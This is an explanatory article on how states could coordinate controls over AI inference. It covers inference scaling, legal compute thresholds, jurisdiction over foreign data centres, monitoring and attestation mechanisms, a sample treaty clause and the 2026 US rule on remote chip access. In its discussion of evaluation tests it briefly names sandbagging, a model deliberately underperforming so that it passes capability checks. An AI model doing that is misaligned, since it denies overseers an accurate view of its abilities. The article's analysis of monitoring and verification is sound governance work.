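# Coordination between states on controls over AI inference

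## What inference controls are and why one state cannot apply them alone

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a question, a piece of software, or the steps of a longer job that the model works through with little supervision. An inference control is any rule or technical measure that monitors, verifies or restricts inference. Examples would include a cloud company's cap on how many requests a customer may send per minute, or an agreement between two governments to check which models run in each other's data centres.

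Governments first approached AI computing power through training, the stage in which a developer builds the model, and the best-known legal limits apply there. Inference has since drawn attention because models now gain a good deal of their ability from computing done while they run, and because developers can spread inference over many sites and countries far more easily than a large training run. Even a government with good laws and willing companies may therefore find that a query it wants to control was processed in another country.

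### Training and inference

In training, a developer feeds a model a very large amount of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. After training, the parameters stay fixed and are copied onto the chips in the computers that will serve users. The deployer, who operates those computers, may be the developer, a cloud company or a government.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an economic difference between training and inference. Developers pay to train a larger model in advance, and that training improves every later answer. Extra computing at inference improves only the answer to the current query, but the deployer can choose where to use it, answering easy questions quickly and using much more computing on hard ones.

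There are three common ways to use inference compute. With repeated sampling, the deployer runs the same question many times and keeps the best answer, which works well when a program can check the answers. With long reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, sometimes using many thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words). With agents, software runs a model in a loop with tools such as a browser or a command line, so that the model can act, read the result and try again for hours.

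The effect of extra inference compute on a model's performance is now fairly well measured, at least for technical work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models increasingly large token budgets without changing their parameters and recorded what they could do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the result as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the strongest models, the same change raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

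In earlier cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the computing budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took twice as much extra computing as the one before. Extra computing doesn't help on every task. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, which AISI explains by saying that agents benefit most where they can check their own work. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods across eight open models and more than thirty billion generated tokens. No single method was best in every case, but for each type of model the best achievable result kept rising with the budget.

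Developers can also plan for repeated sampling when they train a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calculates that a developer who expects to use it should train a substantially smaller model on more data than the standard recipe advises. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so the developer can make more attempts with the same compute.

### Legal thresholds count training

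The EU's AI Act contains the main threshold now in force. Article 51, in the AI Act Service Desk's text of July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The model's developer then has extra duties. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's law SB 53 uses the same figure.

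The European count includes some inference. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", such as generating synthetic data, which is text produced by one model to train another. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing used to generate all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. Running the finished model for customers adds nothing to the total. Ansari (2026) compared the European, American and British instruments in *Beyond Training* and found that none attaches an obligation to inference.

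That leaves a gap whose size one can estimate. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in an early essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offered a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, that is, factors of ten:

effective scale = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and given 10,000 times the usual inference should perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). The 0.7 is a rough estimate, based on findings that ten times more inference is worth between about three and ten times more pre-training. With 10,000 times more inference, that range gives a training equivalent of 10^26 to 10^28 operations. Even the low end is ten times the European threshold.

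The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that the trade holds over so wide a range. In the later and fuller version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) warns that performance often levels off after a few orders of magnitude, and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research. AISI's results suggest that agents now plateau later, since they solved some of its cyber tasks only at 50 million tokens and the latest models kept improving beyond 100 million. Cost still limits anyone who wants such performance for millions of users. It is much less of a limit for someone with a few important tasks, and Ord notes that a person seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon is in that position.

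*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) concludes that any measure of a model's performance should include inference. Ord sees a difficulty in doing the same for regulatory thresholds. A training threshold identifies dangerous models, and a regulator can tell whether a model meets it as soon as training ends. If inference counted too, the same model would fall below the threshold when it answered a simple question and above it when a customer ran it ten thousand times on one problem. The rule would then apply to uses rather than to models, so someone would have to monitor how each model was used.

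Ord wants to keep the thresholds, because the most capable models are still likely to be those with the most training. Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and the code of practice for general-purpose models has developers take inference computing into account. But these measures apply to the model and its developer, and do not limit how much a customer later spends on running the model.

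### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari sorts twenty ways of governing inference into three groups, and companies already use versions of most of them for business reasons.

Monitoring produces evidence about what a system is doing. An everyday example is the usage record. When a business queries a commercial model, the provider counts the input and output tokens and bills for them. The large providers also count reasoning tokens separately. A regulator with these records would know how much a customer had used the model and when, but not what the customer used it for.

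Verification gives an outsider grounds to believe the evidence. In attestation, hardware signs a statement about which software it is running, using a cryptographic key that its operator should not be able to extract. A hospital that rents a "confidential" machine from Google's cloud can ask for such a statement before it sends patient records. Ansari's May 2026 survey of four big vendors found that none offered attestation through the ordinary interface for querying their models.

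Enforcement restricts what a system or its user can do. Providers refuse accounts from countries they do not serve and suspend customers who break their terms. They also limit request rates. In the same survey, Anthropic's entry tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its top standard tier allowed 4,000.

Enforcement depends on the other two, since a cap on tokens has little effect if the deployer can misreport the count. In all these commercial examples, an honest deployer is guarding against suspect customers. Between states, the deployer itself may cheat with a government's backing, and Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state in that role.

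### One query and four governments

Suppose that an engineering firm in Germany queries a model that a Chinese company runs on American-designed chips in a Malaysian data centre. Such a case is plausible. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, observes that Malaysia hosts data centres of both Amazon and Alibaba, which exposes sites in Malaysia to American and Chinese law.

International law recognises a few grounds on which a state can claim authority. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) discusses the two that matter most here. A state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there, and it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. Several states can therefore have valid claims over the same data centre. Which state prevails depends on enforcement power, the company's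 cooperation and existing agreements.

Malaysia has the most control over the site. It can send inspectors, demand the operator's records or cut the power. But it has no authority over the company's engineers in China, who may control the model and the customer accounts. If Malaysia bans a type of query, the company can answer those queries from another country.

China can give the company orders, including about machines abroad. Both China and the United States have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. China could therefore demand the logs of the German firm's queries, or order the company to stop serving that firm. It cannot send inspectors into the building without Malaysia's consent. If Malaysian law forbids what China demands, the company has to choose which law to break.

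Germany can order the firm that sent the query to stop. It would take most further action through the EU, whose AI Act applies to companies in third countries when their systems' output is used in the Union (Article 2). Without this rule, a European firm could avoid the law by contracting the work out to an operator abroad (Recital 22). From August 2026 the Commission can require information from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, have it recalled from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are effective if the company has business in Europe to lose, but they do not give the Commission access to a data centre in Malaysia.

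The United States can refuse to license the export of the chips or attach conditions to the licence. But once the chips are in place, it has no inspectors on the site and no American operator to question, and it would struggle to tell from outside whether anyone was breaking the conditions.

The United States has much more control over a data centre abroad if the operator is American rather than Chinese, because it can give orders to the company that runs the machines. Richardson and colleagues examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American operators ran 18% of them, representing 48% of total investment. Chinese operators accounted for 8% of projects and 5% of investment. These figures are rough because they rely on public announcements up to late 2024 and use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, and because 53% of the projects had no identifiable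 operator. An industry estimate cited in the paper places 54% of the world's computing capacity in the United States itself. No other government comes as close to being able to act alone, but even the United States has little control over Chinese-run data centres inside China, where public data are also limited.

Most governments are far from that position. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped AI chips in public clouds by country. According to the summary of their results in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), a few countries have enough computing to develop advanced models, others have equipment suited mainly to running them, and many have no meaningful capacity. Countries in the second group have little influence over training but could matter a good deal to an agreement on inference.

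A strict rule in one country also tends to push AI work into another. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies keep records, verify their customers' activities and enforce rules. They say the scheme's success depends on adoption by many states, since AI work would otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a simple case, in which a developer rents data centre capacity in a different jurisdiction. Inference can move in seconds. Amazon's cloud already offers customers profiles that route a request across several of its regions, for reasons unrelated to evasion.

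### Allies, rivals and rules imposed abroad

What states need from one another depends on their relationship. Allied governments that harmonise their rules mostly want the same result and are willing to trust each other's regulators. But a company that passes a test in one country may have to repeat it in another, or may shift work to whichever ally has the fewest requirements. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence" for such partners, meaning strategic alliances combined with technical standards and procurement rules that make their systems interoperable. Companies or customers are the most likely to break the rules, and the governments can pursue them together.

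Rivals such as the United States and China could make a limited deal on a few matters where both gain, but neither would trust the other's claims of compliance. Each would need to detect cheating by a government that owns the territory, commands the operators and has the resources to tamper with chips. The UN board concludes that verification without trust or cooperative access would need hardware that detects tampering, joint audits for hidden backdoors, and secure supply chains. It reports that experts disagree about whether verification hardware fit for use between states is feasible. Some expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

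A state can also impose its rules abroad without negotiating, which makes this the quickest approach. The EU does this through access to its market, and the United States through chips and the companies that operate them. The two apply their laws to each other's companies even though they are allies. This approach works only while the other side needs the market or the chips, and it gives that side a reason to look for substitutes. Huynh interprets Malaysia's decision to host both Amazon and Alibaba as a way to keep an alternative available.

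## Which inference controls an agreement between states could operate

Of the twenty inference controls that Ansari compares, fifteen rely on something that a major provider already runs commercially, such as billing records, regional data centres or limits on requests. But Ansari considers only five of the twenty central to an agreement between states, and none of those five yet exists in the form that a suspicious government would need.

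### How Ansari rated the controls

Ansari first asked how ready each control is. A control counts as "currently deployable" if a major provider has the underlying technology in production, even if nobody has built the full control a regulator would want. Fifteen meet that test. Attestation of inference could follow in roughly two to three years, as could logs of which parts of a model handle each query (many large models use only some of their parameters at a time). Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an output, and hardware certificates attached to every output, need perhaps five to ten years of research. Ansari calls the remaining control, metering each query's energy use, speculative.

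Ansari also rates each control by who could use it, across four settings: domestic regulation, an agreement between states, voluntary commitments by industry, and the conditions that cloud platforms impose on what they run. In each setting a control is a "lever" (central to what those in charge can do), supporting, irrelevant or blocked. A lever can still be easy to cheat. Cloud platforms have ten levers, the most of any setting, because every request they serve passes through their own machines. National regulators have seven, an agreement between states has five, and voluntary commitments have one, the exposure of models' written reasoning.

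### Five controls for use across borders

A national regulator can order a provider to hand over its records, so it gains little from cryptographic proof of what they contain. A foreign government can't give that order. But if several states agree on whose signatures to trust, each can use this kind of proof to check the others. They can also combine their records of traffic that crosses their borders, which no single regulator sees in full. Ansari's five levers for an agreement all follow from these two advantages.

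| Control | What goes in | What comes out | What states must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring where providers serve inference | Routing records for each request | Counts and logs of requests by region | A common log format and access to one another's logs |
| Restricting where inference may run | A request and a list of permitted regions | An answer from a permitted region, or a refusal | The list, and recognition of one another's limits |
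| Attestation by a trusted execution environment | The model and software loaded into an isolated part of a processor | A signed statement identifying them | Trusted signing keys and a register of approved models |
| Signed records of agents' tool calls | The model's identity, the tool it called and the instructions it sent | A signature that reveals any later change to the record | Recognition of the signer and its keys, and a policy for checking signatures |
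| Reports of capability evaluations | A model and an agreed test | The result and a description of the test | The tests, the pass marks and an evaluator that all sides accept |

Some monitoring by location already exists. Amazon keeps request logs and quotas for each of its regions. Google can log requests to other companies' models on its platform, but only if the customer uses a regional address rather than the global one. Anthropic has a location setting with two values, "us" and "global". OpenAI lets some customers choose a region for a project but doesn't give them regional logs. If a company moves a restricted type of work from one country to another, the first country's regulator sees traffic fall and the second country's regulator sees it rise. They can tell that the same work has moved only if they compare records.

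These records show where a provider admitted and routed a request, but an operator could still have done the computing somewhere else. Because of this serious gap, Ansari treats location monitoring as dependent on chips that can attest to their own position.

Restricting where inference may run depends on the same thing and uses many of the same settings. Customers currently choose these settings, often to keep data within a particular country. Under an agreement, governments would draw up the list of permitted regions and providers would have to follow it. Ansari rates only this control as a lever in three of the four settings. A government can use domestic law to confine inference to its own territory, but it needs its neighbours' help to keep a particular kind of work out of their territory. Customers would also lose some services under a strict rule, since Google offers some functions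 of its Gemini 3 models only through the global address.

Attestation could let a state confirm that a foreign site was running an approved model without receiving the model's parameters, which the owner would want to keep secret. According to Ansari, ordinary model queries lack attestation because vendors have chosen not to offer it, although the technology exists. Even if vendors did offer it, both states would have to trust whoever made the chips and controls their keys.

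Signed tool calls matter because agents act in the world through tools, which makes a record of the calls the nearest thing to a record of what an agent did. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, and Google signs both reasoning and tool calls. With one of Google's models, the next request fails if a required signature is missing. These signatures let a provider check that a customer has sent back an unaltered record. They do not yet let a foreign inspector verify the record independently, so an agreement would need a stronger version of the control than the one rated "deployable". Even then, a valid signature would show only that the record was intact, and the inspector would still have to judge whether the action was allowed.

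Evaluation reports would be essential to any agreement that limited what models can do, such as how much they can help someone make a biological weapon. Several vendors sell tools for running tests and reporting the results, but none signs the results cryptographically. A developer could test one model and deploy another, or report only the favourable runs. Ansari therefore rates descriptive reports as available now, and reports that an outsider can verify as still needing research. Vendors can also withdraw their tools quickly. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation platform to close on 30 November 2026, less than three months after the date of Ansari's paper.

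### Why filters, licences and off-switches matter less in an agreement

The seven domestic levers are usage records, checks on customers' identity, licences, output filters, geographic limits, rate limits and off-switches. In an agreement between states, only geographic limits remain a lever, and the other six become supporting measures. Each provider operates these controls under national law, and a national authority can fine a provider that neglects them, but a treaty partner cannot. It can ask the other government to require a filter, but it then needs attestation or inspection to show that the filter is switched on.

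A treaty clause requiring "output filtering" would leave much of the detail to others. Amazon sells a filtering layer that customers configure. Anthropic filters on its own servers, OpenAI offers a separate service that customers can choose to call, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm. The clause would cover all of these, though customers can turn some of them down or leave them out. Negotiators could specify one design, but they would have to revise the text whenever the products changed.

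States could not jointly withdraw a licence, because only the national authority that issued it can do so. Rate limits apply to accounts, so a customer with accounts in several countries could stay below the cap in each while exceeding it in total. The governments could agree on a common cap and compare their records, but each provider would still have to count requests and block those above the cap.

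A provider can already slow, suspend or end a customer's access, and states might want a joint off-switch that does the same in emergencies. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, discusses why they would struggle to agree on one. A rival could misuse the switch to gain an advantage in war or industrial competition. But if a few states could veto its use, states might hardly ever use it, even in emergencies. Each government could instead promise to maintain its own off-switch, which avoids this dilemma but is a weaker commitment.

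Ansari rates two controls on agents, sandboxing and action permissions, as irrelevant to an agreement between states. Sandboxing means running an agent's code in an isolated environment, so that a mistake or an attack cannot spread. Action permissions are rules about which tools an agent may use and what it may do with them. A cloud platform can use both controls because it owns the environment where the agent runs. They are harder for states to use because developers configure them separately for each deployment. Of the four vendors, only OpenAI supplies its own sandbox; the other three give customers guidance and leave the sandboxing to them. An inspector would have to examine thousands of customers' settings, which may change whenever a developer adds a tool. States could still promise to require sandboxes at home, but they could give one another little proof that they had done so.

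### How far to trust the ratings

One author made all of these ratings. A second rater, an engineer who had not worked on the paper, independently rated the readiness of seven of the twenty controls. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, where the second rater was more cautious. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 if one-step differences count as partial agreement and 0.53 if they do not, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With only seven controls, changing a single rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13.

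The sample included two of the five levers. The raters agreed on attestation but disagreed on signed tool calls, which the second rater considered two to three years away because nobody has deployed the full chain of evidence. Nobody re-rated the judgements about settings, so the list of five levers has had no independent check.

Some of those judgements also differ between Ansari's text and the accompanying table. In the text, location monitoring is the only control that is a lever in an agreement and nowhere else, but in the table the same is true of attestation and evaluation reports. Mathematical proofs and output certificates are irrelevant or blocked in every setting in the text, but the table lists them as supporting an agreement. The general division between verification for treaties and enforcement for national regulators is persuasive because Ansari gives a reason for it, but the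 exact count of five is less secure.

The evidence comes from the documentation of four American vendors (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) as it stood in May 2026. Ansari searched it by keyword rather than reading it in full; Amazon's guide alone is about 4,800 pages. The survey covers no Chinese provider, a large omission for anyone considering a US-China agreement. It also leaves out organisations that run models on their own machines, as a government might.

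Ansari treats agreements between two states and among many as a single setting because both can create shared institutions. A companion paper on chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), has a separate category for a multilateral treaty with its own inspectors, modeled on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The distinction matters because several of the five levers need an authority that every party trusts, which two rivals may find harder to create than a large group with neutral members.

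### What a rule has to specify

Parties that choose a control still have to define what they have promised. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests restating each promise as a measurable property of models, data or code. For instance, a promise to stop deploying a dangerous model becomes a rule that the model produces no new outputs at scale. This rule gives inspectors something to measure, unlike a promise of "responsible deployment".

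The rule must first identify the models and uses it covers. Harack and colleagues propose that an operator file an "inference plan" before running a model. A full plan would include the model's fingerprint (a short code calculated from its parameters), the chips it will run on, the permitted topics and users, and limits on tokens or computation. The fingerprint and chips alone would be enough for a simple rule, such as one allowing only approved models to run.

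Rules about use are much harder to write. A security company and a criminal can ask a model to find the same software flaw in the same words, and only the context makes one request legitimate. To judge that context, an inspector would need access to private or secret information. Harack and colleagues add that even a small amount of use may be enough for a dangerous act, so an inspector would have to examine a large proportion of queries. A rule about which models may run at which sites is therefore a more realistic starting point for rival states.

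An agreement's size threshold determines which sites it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international controls, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest would monitor any group of 16 H100s, equivalent to two standard servers. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. Two other proposals would require licences above 10^17 or 10^18 operations per second, very roughly 100 or 1,000 H100s. These proposals mainly address the development of dangerous new models, and running a finished model usually takes far fewer chips than training it.

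Baker and colleagues use a higher threshold: thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They count chips in different places together if one entity controls them, which matters because an operator can easily divide inference among sites. They also accept that smaller deployments of an advanced model may be dangerous. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden sites become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A threshold of 100 would cover many more sites than the parties could be confident of finding.

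Negotiators must also decide how to treat models that developers run only for themselves. Exempting this internal use would leave some of the most worrying activity outside the agreement. Baker and colleagues note that checks on public products would miss non-public deployments, including those used for cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unsafe research. The EU's AI Act applies to internal use with narrow exceptions, according to a study that Ansari cites, but nobody has worked out in detail what its duties mean for inference.

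Military use is even more difficult. A complete exemption would let a government put any data centre beyond inspection by giving it to the armed forces, but without one, the government would have to let a rival learn something about its military computing. Harack and colleagues suggest that special hardware could let a military prove compliance without revealing anything else, including where its computers are. They also suggest delaying the checks until the information is less sensitive. But keeping locations secret would make it harder for the other side to confirm that every site has been declared.

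Finally, the rule has to specify what evidence each party must provide, how often, and who may see it. Otherwise a government could comply but refuse to prove it, or provide too little evidence for others to tell whether it had complied.

### A sample rule and its weak points

A fairly modest rule between two states might read as follows:

> Each party shall ensure that no covered model answers queries at a covered site unless the model has passed the agreed test for assistance with biological and chemical weapons. A covered model is any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or derived from such a model. A covered site is any set of chips under one controller, with the combined power of at least 10,000 H100s, that is in the party's territory or run by its companies abroad. The rule applies to internal and military use. Each month, the party shall list which models ran at each covered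 site and on which chips, and keep the supporting records for 180 days.

The phrase "shall ensure" is already contentious for sites abroad. If Malaysia kept inspectors out of a Chinese-run data centre, China could say it had done everything in its power, and the other party could reply that China had promised a result.

Read literally, a rule that no untested model "answers queries" would prohibit the test, because an evaluator has to query the model. The parties would need an exception for testing, and a developer might then describe months of internal work as testing. The parties would also have to decide whether a model answers queries when it generates training data for another model.

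A model could pass an agreed test for dangerous capabilities with a small computing budget and fail it with a larger one, since models did much better in AISI's cyber tests when given more tokens. The parties would therefore have to agree on the test's questions, computing budget and tools, and on who runs it. They would also have to guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability.

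Like the EU's threshold, the figure of 10^25 operations misses smaller models that use a lot of inference. The phrase "derived from" is meant to cover modified copies, and it clearly includes fine-tuned models, which have been trained a little further. It is less clear whether the phrase covers distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one. The new model may contain none of the old one's parameters, so one party could call it a derivative while the other calls it an independent model that happened to learn from similar text.

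If the threshold applies to chips "under one controller", a state could avoid it by splitting its chips among several companies. Three companies with 4,000 H100s each would each fall below the threshold, even if one ministry directed all three. In a rented data centre, the landlord and the tenant could each name the other as the controller.

The figure of 10,000 H100s is less precise than it looks, because other chips have to be converted into H100 equivalents. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and other chips have different ratios, so the conversion depends on the number format. Inference speed also often depends on how quickly a chip can read its memory, which a count of operations does not measure. Each party would prefer the formula that made its own sites look smaller.

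The parties would probably settle the clause on military use last. A government might accept the duty but then claim that a monthly list of chips would reveal how much computing power its military has. The parties could agree to a longer delay for military sites, but they would then need to define a military site and decide whether the definition covers one where a contractor serves both the army and ordinary customers.

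Even the list of models could cause problems. A model's fingerprint changes when anyone alters its parameters, so a routine update would appear as a new model. Developers would object to the delay if every update required a new test, but exempting small updates would require a definition of "small".

The duty to keep records for 180 days goes well beyond current practice. In Ansari's survey, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and allowed approved customers to have no retention, while Google's standard period was 90 days. Those logs can include customers' prompts. A party could argue that "supporting records" means only fingerprints and chip numbers, which are enough to support the monthly list. An inspector who suspected the list was false would also want to see the queries and answers.

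## Limiting computing power rented across borders

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for data centres abroad that let Chinese companies use large numbers of advanced American chips over a network. It did not negotiate the rule with any other government. The rule is the closest thing in force to a cross-border control on inference, because it applies to chips after delivery and depends on who uses them. Its drafters were thinking mostly about training, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes their stated aim of making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. But the rule is based on the number of chips, and a company can use rented chips for either training or inference.

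### How renting replaced buying

In October 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls on advanced chips to cover exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The text did not mention rented computing power. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the top ten importers.

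The Biden administration tried a much wider approach in its last days. The AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), close allies could buy without a licence, many other countries had national caps, and an exception for small orders let a single customer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

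Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did warn suppliers about cloud providers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), a supplier should treat a provider's training of models for Chinese companies as a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use. The warning concerned training, so it had little bearing on providers that only ran finished models for Chinese customers.

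US policy then loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In January 2026 BIS (2026) agreed to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The House of Representatives was meanwhile working on limits to cloud access, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the two moves together sent mixed signals about what Washington wanted. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that in May BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries needed licences for advanced chips wherever they were located. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy even one H100, but could apparently rent large numbers of them from a nearby data centre without a licence.

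### The licence requirement step by step

The November rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", applies first to suppliers. They need a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States if they know the site provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to covered companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is the export-control measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the sum for all the chips involved. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

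Linked data centres count as one towards the threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes them as separate sites whose networks let them operate as a single pool of computing power. An operator that rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Bangkok exceeds the threshold if the two sites share work.

BIS also reinterpreted the 2023 rule so that "for an entity" covers a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. The two tests cover different cases. Suppose an operator has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese company. This is below the new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, but the older rule applies because the customer has 60% of the site's computing power. If the operator had 10,000 H100s and rented out 1,000, the customer would have only 10% of the computing power but would exceed the new threshold.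 Some companies had already planned around the 50% line. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that Nvidia told cloud partners to cap Chinese customers at 49% of new business.

The ownership test is meant to stop a Chinese company from renting through a foreign subsidiary or spin-off. Suppliers must find out whether the data centre's customers are directly or indirectly Chinese-owned or controlled. They must also check whom those customers serve, because on Holland & Knight's reading of the preamble, a licence may be necessary if a non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A Singaporean start-up that rented 800 H100s in Thailand and served a model to a retailer in Shanghai could therefore bring the site within the rule. It is less clear how much of the start-up's capacity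 would count, since the same chips would also answer other customers' queries.

A data centre can come under the rule long after it receives its chips. If an operator in Norway buys chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", although the chips have not moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this applies even to an operator that played no part in importing the chips, and that American operators abroad are not exempt. The National Law Review concludes that the rule does not reach data centres inside the United States, because their chips have never been exported, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent 1,000 of the same kind of chip in Virginia.

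Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

One type of use is exempt. A data centre needs no licence for computing power that serves only a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app, if the supplier files a report with BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this exemption is inconsistent with the preamble, under which operators serving recommender systems also need a licence after 90 days.

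Running a recommender system is inference, so this exemption distinguishes between kinds of inference. The supplier has to report that the chips do nothing else, but the same chips could run a language model when they aren't ranking videos. The rule relies on the supplier's own inquiries to check what the customer is running.

Under a separate requirement, suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Suppliers do not need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but they must report each month on the parties, the product, the quantity and the total processing performance (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This exemption gives American cloud companies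 an advantage over local ones in buying chips. Both still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

As of early December 2026, the rule is in force. BIS published it on 19 November and has since posted answers to common questions. Because it is an "interim final" rule, it took effect without the usual public comment beforehand. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can revise the text afterwards.

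### How much inference fits under the threshold

To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,832. The score is the same with 16-bit numbers, which removes one difficulty with counting in "H100 equivalents". Dividing 12,000,000 by the score gives the number of chips, and The National Law Review has done this for several models:

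| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives the limit as about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, a figure that matches the B200. (The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one customer receive each year without a licence. It is also far below 10,000 H100s, the size under which Koopmanschap and Barten found hidden sites much harder to detect. BIS can set the threshold so low because it relies on suppliers' and operators' records to find the sites.

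The number of tokens that such a cluster could serve depends on the model and on how well the operator runs it. A rough estimate needs four assumptions:

- The chips work with 8-bit numbers. At that length, 12,000,000 TPP is 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 1.3 × 10^23 a day.
- The model uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, with two operations per parameter, so a token costs 8 × 10^10 operations.
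- The chips run all day at 10% of their peak speed. Generating text is usually well below peak because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.
- Reading the users' prompts and looking back over long texts cost nothing extra. This is generous to the operator.

The result is:

1.3 × 10^23 × 0.10 ÷ (8 × 10^10) ≈ 1.6 × 10^11 tokens a day

At 10% of peak speed, that is about 160 billion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per second from each H100. The total would be 80 billion at 5% of peak speed and 320 billion at 20%. A much larger model that used 200 billion parameters per token would produce about 32 billion tokens at 10%.

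The cluster's 160 billion tokens a day would be enough for 160 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. An operator with more worrying plans could use the tokens to run agents instead. The largest budget in AISI's time-horizon tests on cybersecurity tasks was 50 million tokens per attempt, so the cluster could support about 3,200 attempts of that size a day.

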